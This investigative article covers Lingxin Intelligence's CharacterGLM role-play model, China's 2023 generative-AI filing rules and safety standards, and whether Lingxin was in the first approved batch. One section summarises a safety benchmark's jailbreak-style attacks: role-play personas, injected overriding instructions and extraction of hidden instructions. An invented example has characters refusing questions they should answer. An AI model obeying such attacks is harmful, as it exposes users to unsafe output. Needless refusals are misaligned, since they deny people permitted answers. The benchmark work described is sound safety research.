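# Lingxin Intelligence's large model and China's 2023 filing rules for generative AI

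## The company, its model and the rules it faced in 2023

Lingxin Intelligence (聆心智能) was a small Beijing company that developed a large language model for role-play and companionship. Users could hold long conversations with characters such as the Monkey King, the novelist Lu Xun or an invented boyfriend. The company grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department, and it sold other businesses access to its model while testing its own chat product. Reports place Lingxin among the first companies to pass filing (备案), the procedure that a generative AI service in China completes with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The first batch, in August 2023, included 11 models, according to 界面新闻's *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*, which named Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the Chinese Academy of Sciences,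 all much better known than Lingxin.

### Founding and funding

Huang Minlie, an associate professor at Tsinghua who works on dialogue systems and language generation, founded Lingxin in late 2021, according to TechNode. Zhang Yijia was its chief executive in August 2023, and Zheng Shuliang was a co-founder. Both spoke to the news site Huanqiu for *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”* (郑, 2023), the fullest account of what the company said it was building. Other core staff came from Carnegie Mellon University and Google.

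Zhipu AI, a large language model developer founded by Tsinghua alumni in 2019, invested in Lingxin's angel round in 2021 and its Pre-A round in 2023. SEE Fund led the Pre-A round, according to *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing* (Yang, 2023), which was published that February and gave no amount. Zhipu also supplied the base for Lingxin's best-known model, and TechNode reported in September 2023 that Zhipu had bought the whole company. The business database EMIS lists Lingxin as a wholly owned Zhipu subsidiary.

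### Two models under one name

Lingxin used the phrase "super-anthropomorphic large model" (超拟人大模型) for two different models, and it is easy to run them together.

In February 2023, Lingxin's large model was one the company had developed itself. Yang describes it as controllable and configurable, but does not give its size or architecture. The model powered AI Utopia, the company's first product, which opened in December 2022 and let users call up a character by typing a short description.

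CharacterGLM, which Lingxin made with Zhipu, came out in August 2023. 郑 describes it as a deep optimisation of Zhipu's GLM base combined with a full upgrade of Lingxin's earlier super-anthropomorphic model. Tsinghua and Zhipu researchers developed the GLM family of language models, and ChatGLM is its conversational branch.

Any claim that "Lingxin's model" passed filing needs to identify which of the two models passed. If it was the earlier model, a very small company took its own system through the procedure. If it was CharacterGLM, the achievement was rather different, because that model depended on a base from Zhipu, a much stronger partner. Of the two, only CharacterGLM has a published technical description, so the following account of the mechanism applies to it.

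### How a character works

Earlier research on chatbots with a "persona" mostly gave the system a few facts, such as a name, a gender and some hobbies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), mainly from Tsinghua, Lingxin and Zhipu, thought this was too little to produce a recognisable individual. Their paper, *CharacterGLM*, divides a character into attributes and behaviours. Attributes stay fixed or change slowly, and cover identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, social relationships and other facts such as skills. They mainly determine the content of a reply, while behaviours determine its tone. Behaviours include catchphrases, dialect, favourite words and temperament, such as gentleness or coldness. For example, an elderly character might speak formally where a teenager would use current slang.

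Configuring a character means writing these things down in a profile. The profile becomes a passage of ordinary prose that goes before the conversation as a prompt. The model generates each reply from this description and the dialogue so far, so adding a character requires a new description but no new training.

One can instruct any chat model in this way, but Zhou and colleagues argue that general-purpose assistants do it badly, and worse as the conversation gets longer, so they trained a model on the format itself. Crowd workers turned profiles into fluent descriptions, and the team used Claude-2, then Anthropic's current model, to summarise, paraphrase and restyle them. The team then joined each description to its dialogue and fine-tuned ChatGLM on the result, at sizes from 6 billion to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each extra version of a description gave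 another training example for the same dialogue, which was meant to help the model generalise so that a character would not depend on one particular wording of its profile.

Zheng Shuliang told Huanqiu that the system builds its memory by extracting information from the user's and the character's messages during the conversation and saving it to a private database. He said that later replies draw on this database as well as on the profile, and that this prevents "catastrophic forgetting". Researchers normally use that term for a network losing old skills when it learns new ones, but here it seems to mean only that the character loses track of what a user told it. By his account, the memory is a component of the product outside the language model.

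It is hard to judge how well this worked. Three months later, Zhou and colleagues put long-term memory first among the problems they left for future work, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They also listed the "growth" of characters, although Lingxin had already advertised growth as one of CharacterGLM's six abilities (the others were personality, knowledge, ability, socialisation and values). The two accounts are compatible if the database was an early engineering fix and the researchers had something more ambitious in mind. Neither account includes a test of whether a character could recall a conversation from the week before.

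The sources are vaguest about how the model fits its replies to a user's mood. 郑 reports that the model responds to the user's emotion in real time and credits years of work on empathetic dialogue at CoAI, the Tsinghua research group Huang belongs to. The paper describes no separate component that detects emotion. Most likely, the model learned this from its training conversations, in which people reacted to each other's feelings, and the profile determined whether the reaction was warm or cold. The replies also include stage directions in brackets, which is what Lingxin meant by the expression of "non-verbal information". In one sample dialogue, a stage direction shows an innkeeper from a television comedy hurrying to explain herself before she tells a departing waiter that she likes only him.

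### Training data and ratings

The training dialogues came from four sources:

- Crowd workers talked in pairs, one playing a character from a written profile and the other playing a user or a second character from the same world.
- GPT-4 generated profiles and conversations. Its Chinese read like formal prose, so workers rewrote it in a more colloquial style.
- Workers extracted two-person dialogues by hand from scripts and novels, because automatic extraction lost the context and mixed up the speakers.
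- Early users talked to a prototype and corrected any reply they disliked until it suited them, and the team fed the corrected conversations back into training.

The characters fell into four categories: celebrities, daily life, games and videos, and "virtual love", which included stock figures such as the overbearing boss. Zhou and colleagues released 1,034 of the human role-play dialogues, averaging nearly 16 rounds each and covering 250 characters and 32,816 utterances. They do not give the size of the full corpus.

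To evaluate the model, ten annotators each invented two characters and talked to CharacterGLM and ten rival systems for at least 20 turns, then scored each system from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average scores that Zhou and colleagues reported.

| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM, 66 billion | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.99 |
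| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 5.00 |
| CharacterGLM, 12 billion | 3.33 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 4.92 |
| CharacterGLM, 6 billion | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 4.92 |
| ChatGLM2 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 4.74 |

CharacterGLM's lead of 0.06 over GPT-4 is too small to be meaningful, especially since the scores came from ten annotators working for the model's own developers. Zhou and colleagues call the two models "comparable" in their discussion, which is about right. The differences within the CharacterGLM family are much larger. The 6-billion version, the only one outsiders could download, scored more than a full point below the largest, which they could use only through the developers' interface. ChatGLM2, the general assistant from Tsinghua and Zhipu, came last. That suggests the character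 training improved scores considerably, though ChatGLM2's size is undisclosed, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in size.

The safety column is closest to a regulator's concerns but is the least informative. Nearly every system scored close to 5. The annotators chatted with characters they had made up, and the paper describes no attempt to provoke the models into forbidden output.

In a second experiment, annotators compared replies from two models playing the same character and picked the better one at every turn. Across 24 characters, Lingxin's largest CharacterGLM model won 44 per cent of turns against GPT-4 and lost 45 per cent. Against MiniMax, a Chinese rival also specialised in characters, it won 48 per cent and lost 45 per cent. CharacterGLM did best against GPT-4 in virtual love, the kind of conversation a companionship product offers, winning by 55 to 41. It lost to GPT-4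 in the other three categories by 4 to 8 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the neutral stance of the GPT models, which seems plausible.

The CharacterGLM paper also claims a strength in "long-term interaction", because the model's margin over MiniMax rose from minus 3 points in the first five turns to plus 7 in turns 16 to 20, but twenty turns is a single sitting. In love scenes, where lasting attachment would matter most, the margin went from plus 4 to plus 1, then to minus 8 and back to plus 1, with no trend. In a separate count of errors, 5.3 per cent of CharacterGLM's replies repeated earlier material, against 17.3 per cent for GPT-4, but GPT-4 broke character less often, in 3.5 per cent of replies against 8.0.

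### AiU, Echo and the business customers

Lingxin's own consumer product built on CharacterGLM was AiU, which 郑 describes as an interest community connecting people with AI. Users would create characters, talk to them freely and shape them over time, while the characters retained their preferences. In early August 2023, AiU was still in closed testing.

TechNode reports that in August Lingxin began invitation-only testing of "Echo", a large language model for empathy and companionship that the company had developed with the CoAI group. The timing and purpose fit AiU well, but AiU was an application and TechNode calls Echo a model. Echo could be AiU under another name, the model AiU ran on, or a separate product. Neither TechNode nor 郑 connects the two names, so any link between them is a guess, and an official entry for one should not count as an entry for the other.

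Lingxin's work with other businesses was further along. An unnamed video app used Lingxin's API, which lets other companies' software call its model, to recreate six characters from a hit drama in a group chat that viewers could join. The digital-human company 数字栩生 combined CharacterGLM with its own interactive avatars. The children's education company 洪恩 worked with Lingxin on a question-and-answer product with a character as its guide. 郑 says that this product uses CharacterGLM and that it went live in the first quarter of 2023, months before CharacterGLM's release. Presumably it started on the earlier model and switched later, and the company's publicity did not clearly distinguish the two.

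Lingxin also had earlier customers. It worked with the car brand Beyonca on an in-car assistant, and with the mental health platform Haoxinqing (好心情) on a digital companion that grew out of Emohaa, Lingxin's "emotional healing" chatbot. Lingxin is no longer independent, but Emohaa is still available. Zhipu (智谱 AI) now lists it in its developer documentation as a counselling model, priced at 15 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge), and warns that it cannot replace professional therapy.

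### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) took effect on 15 August 2023, while AiU was in testing. The CAC issued them on 10 July with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. Article 2 applies them to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. Coverage therefore depends on who can use the system, regardless of the developer's size or the model's purpose. Training CharacterGLM and trying it out on ten annotators was internal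 research, while a companion chatbot that anyone in China could sign up for was a public service. AiU's closed test is harder to classify because the Measures do not define "the public". Article 22 also counts organisations that provide a generative service through an API as providers. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, an entry in the CAC's registry of algorithms, from any service with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase either, but a community where users create characters and talk with them would have a weaker case for being excluded than a private writing tool would.

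## What a company had to submit and prove before a public launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and algorithm filing. The assessment follows "relevant state provisions", which the article does not name. Algorithm filing follows the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and a provider must update or cancel its entry when circumstances change. The text issued by the CAC (国家网信办) does not mention a separate filing for the model or the service, which developed in practice around the security assessment. People usually mean this separate filing when they say a Chinese model has "passed", and Lingxin reportedly completed it.

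Lingxin had reason to care how broadly regulators would read the article's test of "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization". A week after the Measures took effect, the law firm Han Kun (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, cited a definition in the 2018 security assessment rules, which cover forums, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people for a particular activity. Han Kun advised reading the definition broadly. It also warned that a test version might count as a public service once it had enough users, and that selling to businesses might not exempt a provider if those businesses served the general public. On that reading, both AiU's closed test and the group chat Lingxin supplied to a video app could have fallen under the Measures.

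Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services, saying they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

### The duties an assessment had to cover

The Measures do not set out a test, but their other articles indicate what a provider would have to show.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Of the four kinds of dialogue used to train CharacterGLM, those written by crowd workers look easiest to defend. Dialogues from scripts and novels raise a question of copyright, and the chats that early users corrected raise a question of consent. Article 8 requires providers to write rules for data labelling, train the labellers, and spot-check their work.

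Article 4 lists prohibited content, including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information. It also requires steps against discrimination and forbids harm to other people's health, likeness, reputation or privacy. These last protections may have been more relevant to Lingxin than to the maker of a writing assistant, because Lingxin's characters included celebrities and virtual lovers.

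Other duties apply to the running service. A provider must state who the service is for and take measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on or addicted to it (Article 10). It must not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user (Article 11), which makes it harder to run an AI companion that builds its memory from what users tell it. Generated images, video and similar content must carry labels under the deep synthesis rules (Article 12). When illegal content appears, the provider must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities (Article 14). It must also provide an accessible complaints channel with published time limits (Article 15).

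Regulators can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning and order corrections, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### Algorithm filing and filing of the service

Algorithm filing is the older and easier procedure. Under the 2022 rules, a provider files through a CAC website within ten working days of starting the service, so it can launch before filing. It enters information about the company, then the algorithm, then the products that use it. The Guangzhou industry bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company handles its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication. Regulators have 30 working days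 to decide, but Han Kun put the usual wait at two to three months because regulators often asked for corrections.

In January 2023, the deep synthesis rules extended algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products.

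A company files the service through a provincial cyberspace office before launch, and officials test the model. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described a "dual registration system" in which filing the algorithm was largely a formality, while filing the service could take several rounds of testing and retraining. One of them said of its legal basis, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

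Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies merely registering their assessments with local offices, whereas Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for chatbots open to the public. A company cannot fail outright, since it can adjust the model and try again, but it may have to keep doing so for a long time.

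An entry for Lingxin in the algorithm registry would show that the company had described an algorithm to the CAC, but not that officials had tested a model and cleared it for release.

### From the provincial office to the CAC

Detailed accounts of the procedure date from well after August 2023. Shanghai's office, for example, issued its procedure on 30 April 2024, according to Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The fullest description of the route in Beijing, where Lingxin was based, comes from a Chinese legal team, Zhiqing Rican (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*:

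1. The company telephones the Beijing cyberspace office, fills in an information form and returns it by email with a description of the model. Then it waits its turn.
2. If the office decides that the model needs filing, it calls the company in for an on-site test. A company that passes receives the formal application form.
3. The company's technical, legal and data staff assess the service and prepare the documents.
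4. The company submits everything, along with working test accounts.
5. The Beijing office reviews the papers and the model. It sends problems back for correction and passes a successful case up to the CAC.
6. The CAC reviews the papers and tests the model again, consulting bodies such as the industry ministry and the police. If satisfied, it issues a filing number.

The application form covers the model's functions, intended users, training data and computing resources, and any filed model it is built on. Five attachments are required: the security assessment report, the user service agreement, the data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A product that only calls an already filed model can use the lighter registration procedure, but Zhiqing Rican advises that fine-tuning the model makes the full filing necessary. By that later standard, CharacterGLM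 would have needed its own filing even if Zhipu's base model already had one.

Guangdong also requires ten test accounts with the provider's filters switched on and ten with them off. Officials can then see whether the model itself avoids forbidden answers or a filter blocks them.

Zhiqing Rican allows about five months for preparation: one for data, two for training and two for adjustments. The Measures took effect only five weeks after they were issued. Companies that passed in August 2023 must either have done much of the work already, perhaps since the draft Measures came out in April, or have faced a lighter procedure. Bit Wise's lawyers said that the procedure kept changing and that companies' experiences might differ.

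On 2 April 2024, more than seven months after the first batch, the CAC released a list giving each model's name, filing entity, territory and number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*. Provincial offices announce new filings on a rolling basis, and the CAC gathers them into periodic notices. The notice for January and February 2026 covered 48 newly filed services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. These notices leave out unsuccessful applications, so a missing name could mean that a company failed, withdrew or never applied.

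### The tests written down in 2024 and 2025

In August 2023, Han Kun wrote that detailed rules for assessing generative AI had yet to appear, so applicants had no published standard to meet. The CAC, the police and the industry ministry all had older assessment systems that might apply, and it was unclear whether these systems would merge. Based on industry experience, the firm expected a substantial review of staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content checks.

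The first draft of a detailed test, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), followed on 11 October. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came out on 29 February 2024 as TC260-003. Zhipu and Tsinghua helped draft it, but Lingxin did not. The test may reflect what officials were already asking for in 2023, but there is no evidence that Lingxin had to meet its figures.

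TC260-003 names 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values" (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling (2). A provider builds three sets of questions around them:

- At least 2,000 questions test whether the model's answers are safe. They cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.
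- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. They cover the 17 risks in the first two groups.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

The third set stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything political. TC260-003 also requires a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and bars data sources in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report, although the legal representative may also fill one of the other roles.

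The national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. It puts the 90 per cent pass rate for answers in its main text and moves the question banks, data samples and refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods. It also relaxes a rule that users of a role-play app could easily trigger. Under TC260-003, providers were to act, for instance by suspending service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The national standard lets the provider set the number.

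### An imagined role-play chatbot

The company and its results in this example are invented, and the thresholds come from TC260-003, which did not exist in August 2023. Suppose the company offers 600 ready-made characters and has trained its model on 200,000 dialogues.

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result | Limit for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 bad dialogues |
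| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 400 bad dialogues in 20,000 |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The provider checks the answers by hand, with keywords and with a classification model, and at least 90 per cent must pass each check.

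The data passes, with 128 bad dialogues in the manual sample and 300 in the software sample. The answers also pass, with human reviewers finding 68 bad ones in 1,000 and the software finding fewer. But the model refuses only 279 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 93 per cent. Most of the 21 failures occur when the model is playing a villain, because a polite refusal would be out of character.

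So the company trains its characters to step out of their roles when a request becomes dangerous. Refusals rise to 291, but the model also declines 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, which is 7 per cent and over the limit. Some of these refusals are overcautious. Others come from characters such as a Tang dynasty poet who says he has never heard of a modern city. That is good role-play, but an examiner might well count it as a refusal. TC260-003 lets a specialised model leave irrelevant subjects out of the questions it should answer, but the company must then add them to the questions it should refuse, so the poet would have to decline modern geography every time.

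The 68 bad answers could also be concentrated in a few characters. With 1,000 questions spread over 600 characters, each gets fewer than two on average. If 30 of the characters are villains, they receive about 50 questions. They could answer 40 of those badly while the other characters answer only 28 of their 950 badly. The product would pass with 93.2 per cent even though its villains answered four in five questions badly, and users who like villains will talk mostly to them. A plain assistant has one default manner, so its average better predicts what each user will see. TC260-003 does not specify how many characters to test, and no fixed sample could cover the ones users write themselves.

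Examiners also have to decide whether a line of fiction promotes violence, the risk listed in TC260-003, or only depicts it, as when a bandit threatens a traveller. The answer may depend on the previous twenty turns of the conversation, which a bank of single questions leaves out.

### The Tsinghua group's safety test

Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua had identified the role-play problem before the Measures existed. Its safety test, published in April 2023 in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), treated role-play as one of six "instruction attacks", meaning requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. If a user assigns a model the role of an extremist, for example, the model may produce extremist content by following the role too faithfully. This is misuse of a general assistant, but CharacterGLM was trained to adopt a role and stay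 in it.

The other attacks included slipping in an instruction that overrides the original question, extracting the model's hidden instructions, and asking for harmful information while pretending to want to avoid it. The test also had eight ordinary categories: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. Crowd workers wrote 8,881 prompts and earned double pay for any that drew an unsafe reply. Sun and colleagues kept about three quarters of the prompts private. An OpenAI model, InstructGPT, classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and a model's overall score was the average of its percentages of safe replies in the 14 categories.

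Sun and colleagues tested 15 models. One of them, MiniChat, appears on the leaderboard under the joint name of Huang's group and Lingxin. It had 10 billion parameters, and the paper's link for it leads to a site called AI-topia, so it was probably the model behind Lingxin's AI Utopia, or one closely related to it. MiniChat came fourth with 92.18, behind ChatGPT on 98.37 and two versions of ChatGLM on about 97. It scored 97.07 on the ordinary categories but only 85.65 on the attacks. An older dialogue model from the same two organisations, OPD, scored 46.74 overall. Sun and colleagues also found that other models trained to follow instructions were much safer than earlier ones built for open conversation.

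These scores are better evidence about safety than the near-perfect marks in the CharacterGLM paper, because the prompts were meant to provoke unsafe answers. They are still limited, because Huang's group designed the test and also helped build MiniChat, and another language model marked the answers. Sun and colleagues tested only single prompts and left conversations of several turns for later work. The test also did not include CharacterGLM, which came out four months later.

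Lingxin's founder therefore led a group that already had more than four times the 2,000 questions TC260 would later ask for. But Tsinghua's test has one category for sensitive topics, mainly political ones, while TC260-003 lists eight risks under socialist core values. The experience would have been useful in preparing an application, but Sun and colleagues do not mention filing, and no source connects their test with Lingxin's reported filing.

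## Official lists and press reports on whether Lingxin was in the first batch

No known official entry confirms that Lingxin passed filing in August 2023, and it is unclear where the claim first appeared. Press reports account for all but one or two of the 11 places in the first batch, so Lingxin could still have held one of them, but most of the evidence suggests a mix-up with another kind of filing or another company's filing.

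### Looking for the original claim

Two news reports from the relevant weeks describe the company. One, 郑's article on CharacterGLM, is timestamped 5 August 2023, ten days before the Interim Measures took effect. It covers the model, the closed test of AiU and the business partners, but does not mention filing, which is unsurprising at that date.

TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) does not mention Lingxin being in the first batch, an omission that is harder to explain. It summarises a 22 September article by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, published three weeks after the first batch. A place in that batch would have been some of Lingxin's best news that year and an obvious thing to mention in a story about its sale. However, the summary is only one paragraph long, and TechNode may have left out details that 36Kr included.

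No company statement making the claim has been found either, so its original wording can't be checked. The wording matters because "first batch" could mean at least three things: the models that passed in August 2023; the first list of deep synthesis algorithms, which the CAC published in June 2023; or the first consolidated list of filed services, from April 2024. A company profile written a year or two later could easily have confused them.

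### The batch of 31 August 2023

The CAC did not publish its consolidated list until spring 2024, so the names in the first batch come from the press and the companies. Yicai Global's *The first batch of large models successfully filed* (2023) cited a research note from the brokerage Zheshang Securities that named eight. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) listed the same eight in January. The last column of the table shows which developers, according to Zheshang, had announced by 1 September that their service was open to everyone.

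| Developer | Model or service | Announced as open |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | ERNIE Bot | Yes |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | Yes |
| SenseTime | SenseChat | Yes |
| ByteDance | Skylark, also called Yunque | No |
| Zhipu | GLM, or the chat service Zhipu Qingyan | No |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zidong Taichu | No |
| MiniMax | ABAB | No |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Shusheng | No |

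Other reports, including one by 界面新闻, counted 11. Li (2023), in *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin*, explains that 11 companies and institutions obtained approval in late August and that eight of their models became available to the public on 31 August, so the two totals do not conflict. Zheshang's note suggests that "available" was an overstatement, since only three developers had announced an opening. Later counts are also consistent with 11. TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) put the first batch at "about 10", and the January article put it at "more than eight".

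That leaves three developers to identify. The speech technology company iFlytek was very probably one of them. Ma (2023) reported in *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public* that iFlytek opened its SparkDesk model on 5 September, after the authorities had approved it. According to Zheshang, the company had tentatively planned to open it on 1 September, a date it could hardly have set without expecting approval by the end of August.

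Alibaba may also have been in the first batch. The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, drawing on Reuters, includes it alongside Baidu and ByteDance. Zheshang's note lists Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, iFlytek's model and one from the security company 360 as the next to open, but it does not state that they had already passed, and 360 did not announce its opening until 20 September. The note is therefore weak grounds for adding the three to the eight to make 11, which would leave no place for Lingxin. It is safer to conclude that nine members of the batch are fairly certain and two are not, or one if Reuters was right about Alibaba.

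Lingxin would also have been unusual in the first batch. In January 2024, the South China Morning Post's *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications* contrasted the industry-specific models in the latest batch with the general ones approved before. The November batch already included a mathematics model, so the contrast is not exact, but it fits the eight names from August. MiniMax, the rival that came close to CharacterGLM in the Tsinghua ratings, passed with ABAB, its general model.

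### November and the rest of the year

The second batch is easier to reconstruct. TMTPost reported about 11 models in November, and its January article names 11, with 4 November as the approval date:

- NetEase Youdao's Zi Yue
- Mianbi Intelligence's Luca
- Mobvoi's Sequence Monkey
- Kunlun's Tiangong
- Meituan's own model
- Zhihu's Zhihaitu AI
- Moonshot's model
- Kingsoft Office's WPS AI
- TAL Education's MathGPT
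- 360's Qiyuan
- Ant Group's Bailing

Lingxin is not on this list. Because the number of names matches the reported total, this absence is stronger evidence than Lingxin's absence from the incomplete August list. By the end of 2023, four more developers had announced filings: Shenyan Technology, Lanzhou Technology, Zhongke Wenge, and Alibaba for its Quark model.

Together, these names fall far short of the official total. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the CAC counted 64 filed services by December 2023. *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (MLex, 2025) implies the same count, since it reports 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year. TMTPost's tally in late January 2024 was "over 40", including the 14 models that had just passed, which leaves around 30 from 2023, roughly half of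 that year's filings. Some of the January approvals may carry December dates in the CAC's records, but that would explain only part of the gap.

Lingxin's absence from the press lists is therefore only weak evidence that it did not file at some point in 2023. It is much stronger evidence that Lingxin did not file in August, when probably only one or two places were unaccounted for, compared with about thirty over the rest of the year. If we knew only that Lingxin had filed by December without the press noticing, a date after August would be much more likely.

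Getting into the first batch in August 2023 would have been a rare achievement for any small developer. The batch included only 11 developers. TMTPost cites a Beijing white paper that counted 254 companies and academic institutions in China with models of over a billion parameters by October 2023, 122 of them in Beijing.

### What the official lists could settle

The best place to check is the consolidated list of 2 April 2024, which the CAC has kept updating. If Lingxin has its own entry, DataGuidance's description of the list suggests it should appear under Beijing and the company's legal name, 北京聆心智能科技有限公司. The model's name is harder to predict because the company used "super-anthropomorphic large model", CharacterGLM, AiU and Echo within a few months. No published account of the list quotes such an entry, and its existence remains unconfirmed.

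An entry for Lingxin would prove only that it had filed by the spring of 2024, unless the entry carried a date or a number that could be dated. A missing entry would not rule out an earlier filing, because Zhipu had by then owned Lingxin for about six months and could have taken over the filing or let it lapse along with the product.

The deep synthesis lists are a separate series. They cover algorithm filing, in which officials do not test the model as they do when a service files. TechNode reported in June 2023 that the first list had 41 companies, about half of them prominent, including affiliates of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and iFlytek. Lingxin could be among the twenty or so less familiar names. A second list followed in September. Lingxin's presence on either list is unconfirmed, as is its presence on the consolidated list.

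The CAC continued to publish lists of deep synthesis algorithms after it began publishing filed services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* dates the fifth list to 11 April 2024, nine days after the consolidated list. An algorithm entry would have been ordinary for a company such as Lingxin, which supplied its model to other businesses, since the deep synthesis rules cover suppliers too.

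### Four ways the claim could have arisen

If the claim is true and Lingxin completed its own filing in August without publicity, it would hold one of the last places in the batch, and the consolidated list should show an entry unless someone later transferred or cancelled it. An announcement would also be expected. In January 2024, the start-up Frontis said on its official account that two of its models had passed, the same day TMTPost reported their batch. Frontis resembles Lingxin on paper, since a Tsinghua professor founded it at the end of 2021. Some companies were less forthcoming, such as Xiaomi, which told TMTPost it was unaware of its own approval. But the obvious next step for Lingxin after approval was to open its chat product, and no report says that AiU or Echo opened that September.

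News of CharacterGLM's release came less than four weeks before the first batch, which may have left it little time to go through the procedure. A recent version could still be approved, since iFlytek upgraded SparkDesk on 15 August and opened it three weeks later. But SparkDesk had been around since May, and CharacterGLM had no comparable record under that name. Lingxin's earlier model, in use since December 2022, would have had more time to complete the procedure.

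A later filing is easier to fit into the record. Lingxin would only have to be one of the thirty or so services that the press missed, and a profile writer could have stretched "one of the first" into "the first batch". The January 2024 batch shows that character chat could pass the filing process, since it included an iReader chat programme that lets users talk to established characters, some of them to discuss books. That programme is much closer to Lingxin's work than anything among the eight names from August. But after Zhipu bought Lingxin, it had less reason to file in Lingxin's name than in its own, so a later filing is most plausible in the few weeks between the first batch and late September, or if an application was already under way.

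The claim might also describe an algorithm filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires one, so a company with only an algorithm entry could truthfully say it had completed a filing under the Measures. Journalists also blurred the two procedures. TechNode listed "large models" as one of the categories in the June list of algorithms, and TMTPost wrote in January that the deep synthesis lists held more than 240 "large model and AI technology projects", nearly four times the 64 filed services that the CAC had counted by December 2023. On numbers alone, a small company described as "filed" was more likely to have the algorithm entry. If this explanation is right, Lingxin should appear in the June or September list, but it need not have launched a product or announced anything. The June list would explain the phrase "first batch", though not the August date.

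Finally, the filing may have been Zhipu's. Zhipu was in the August batch, CharacterGLM was built on Zhipu's GLM base, and Lingxin soon became a Zhipu subsidiary. A later account could easily have shortened "a model built on GLM, which passed in the first batch" to "a model which passed in the first batch". In that case there would be an entry for Zhipu and none for Lingxin, which matches the press lists.

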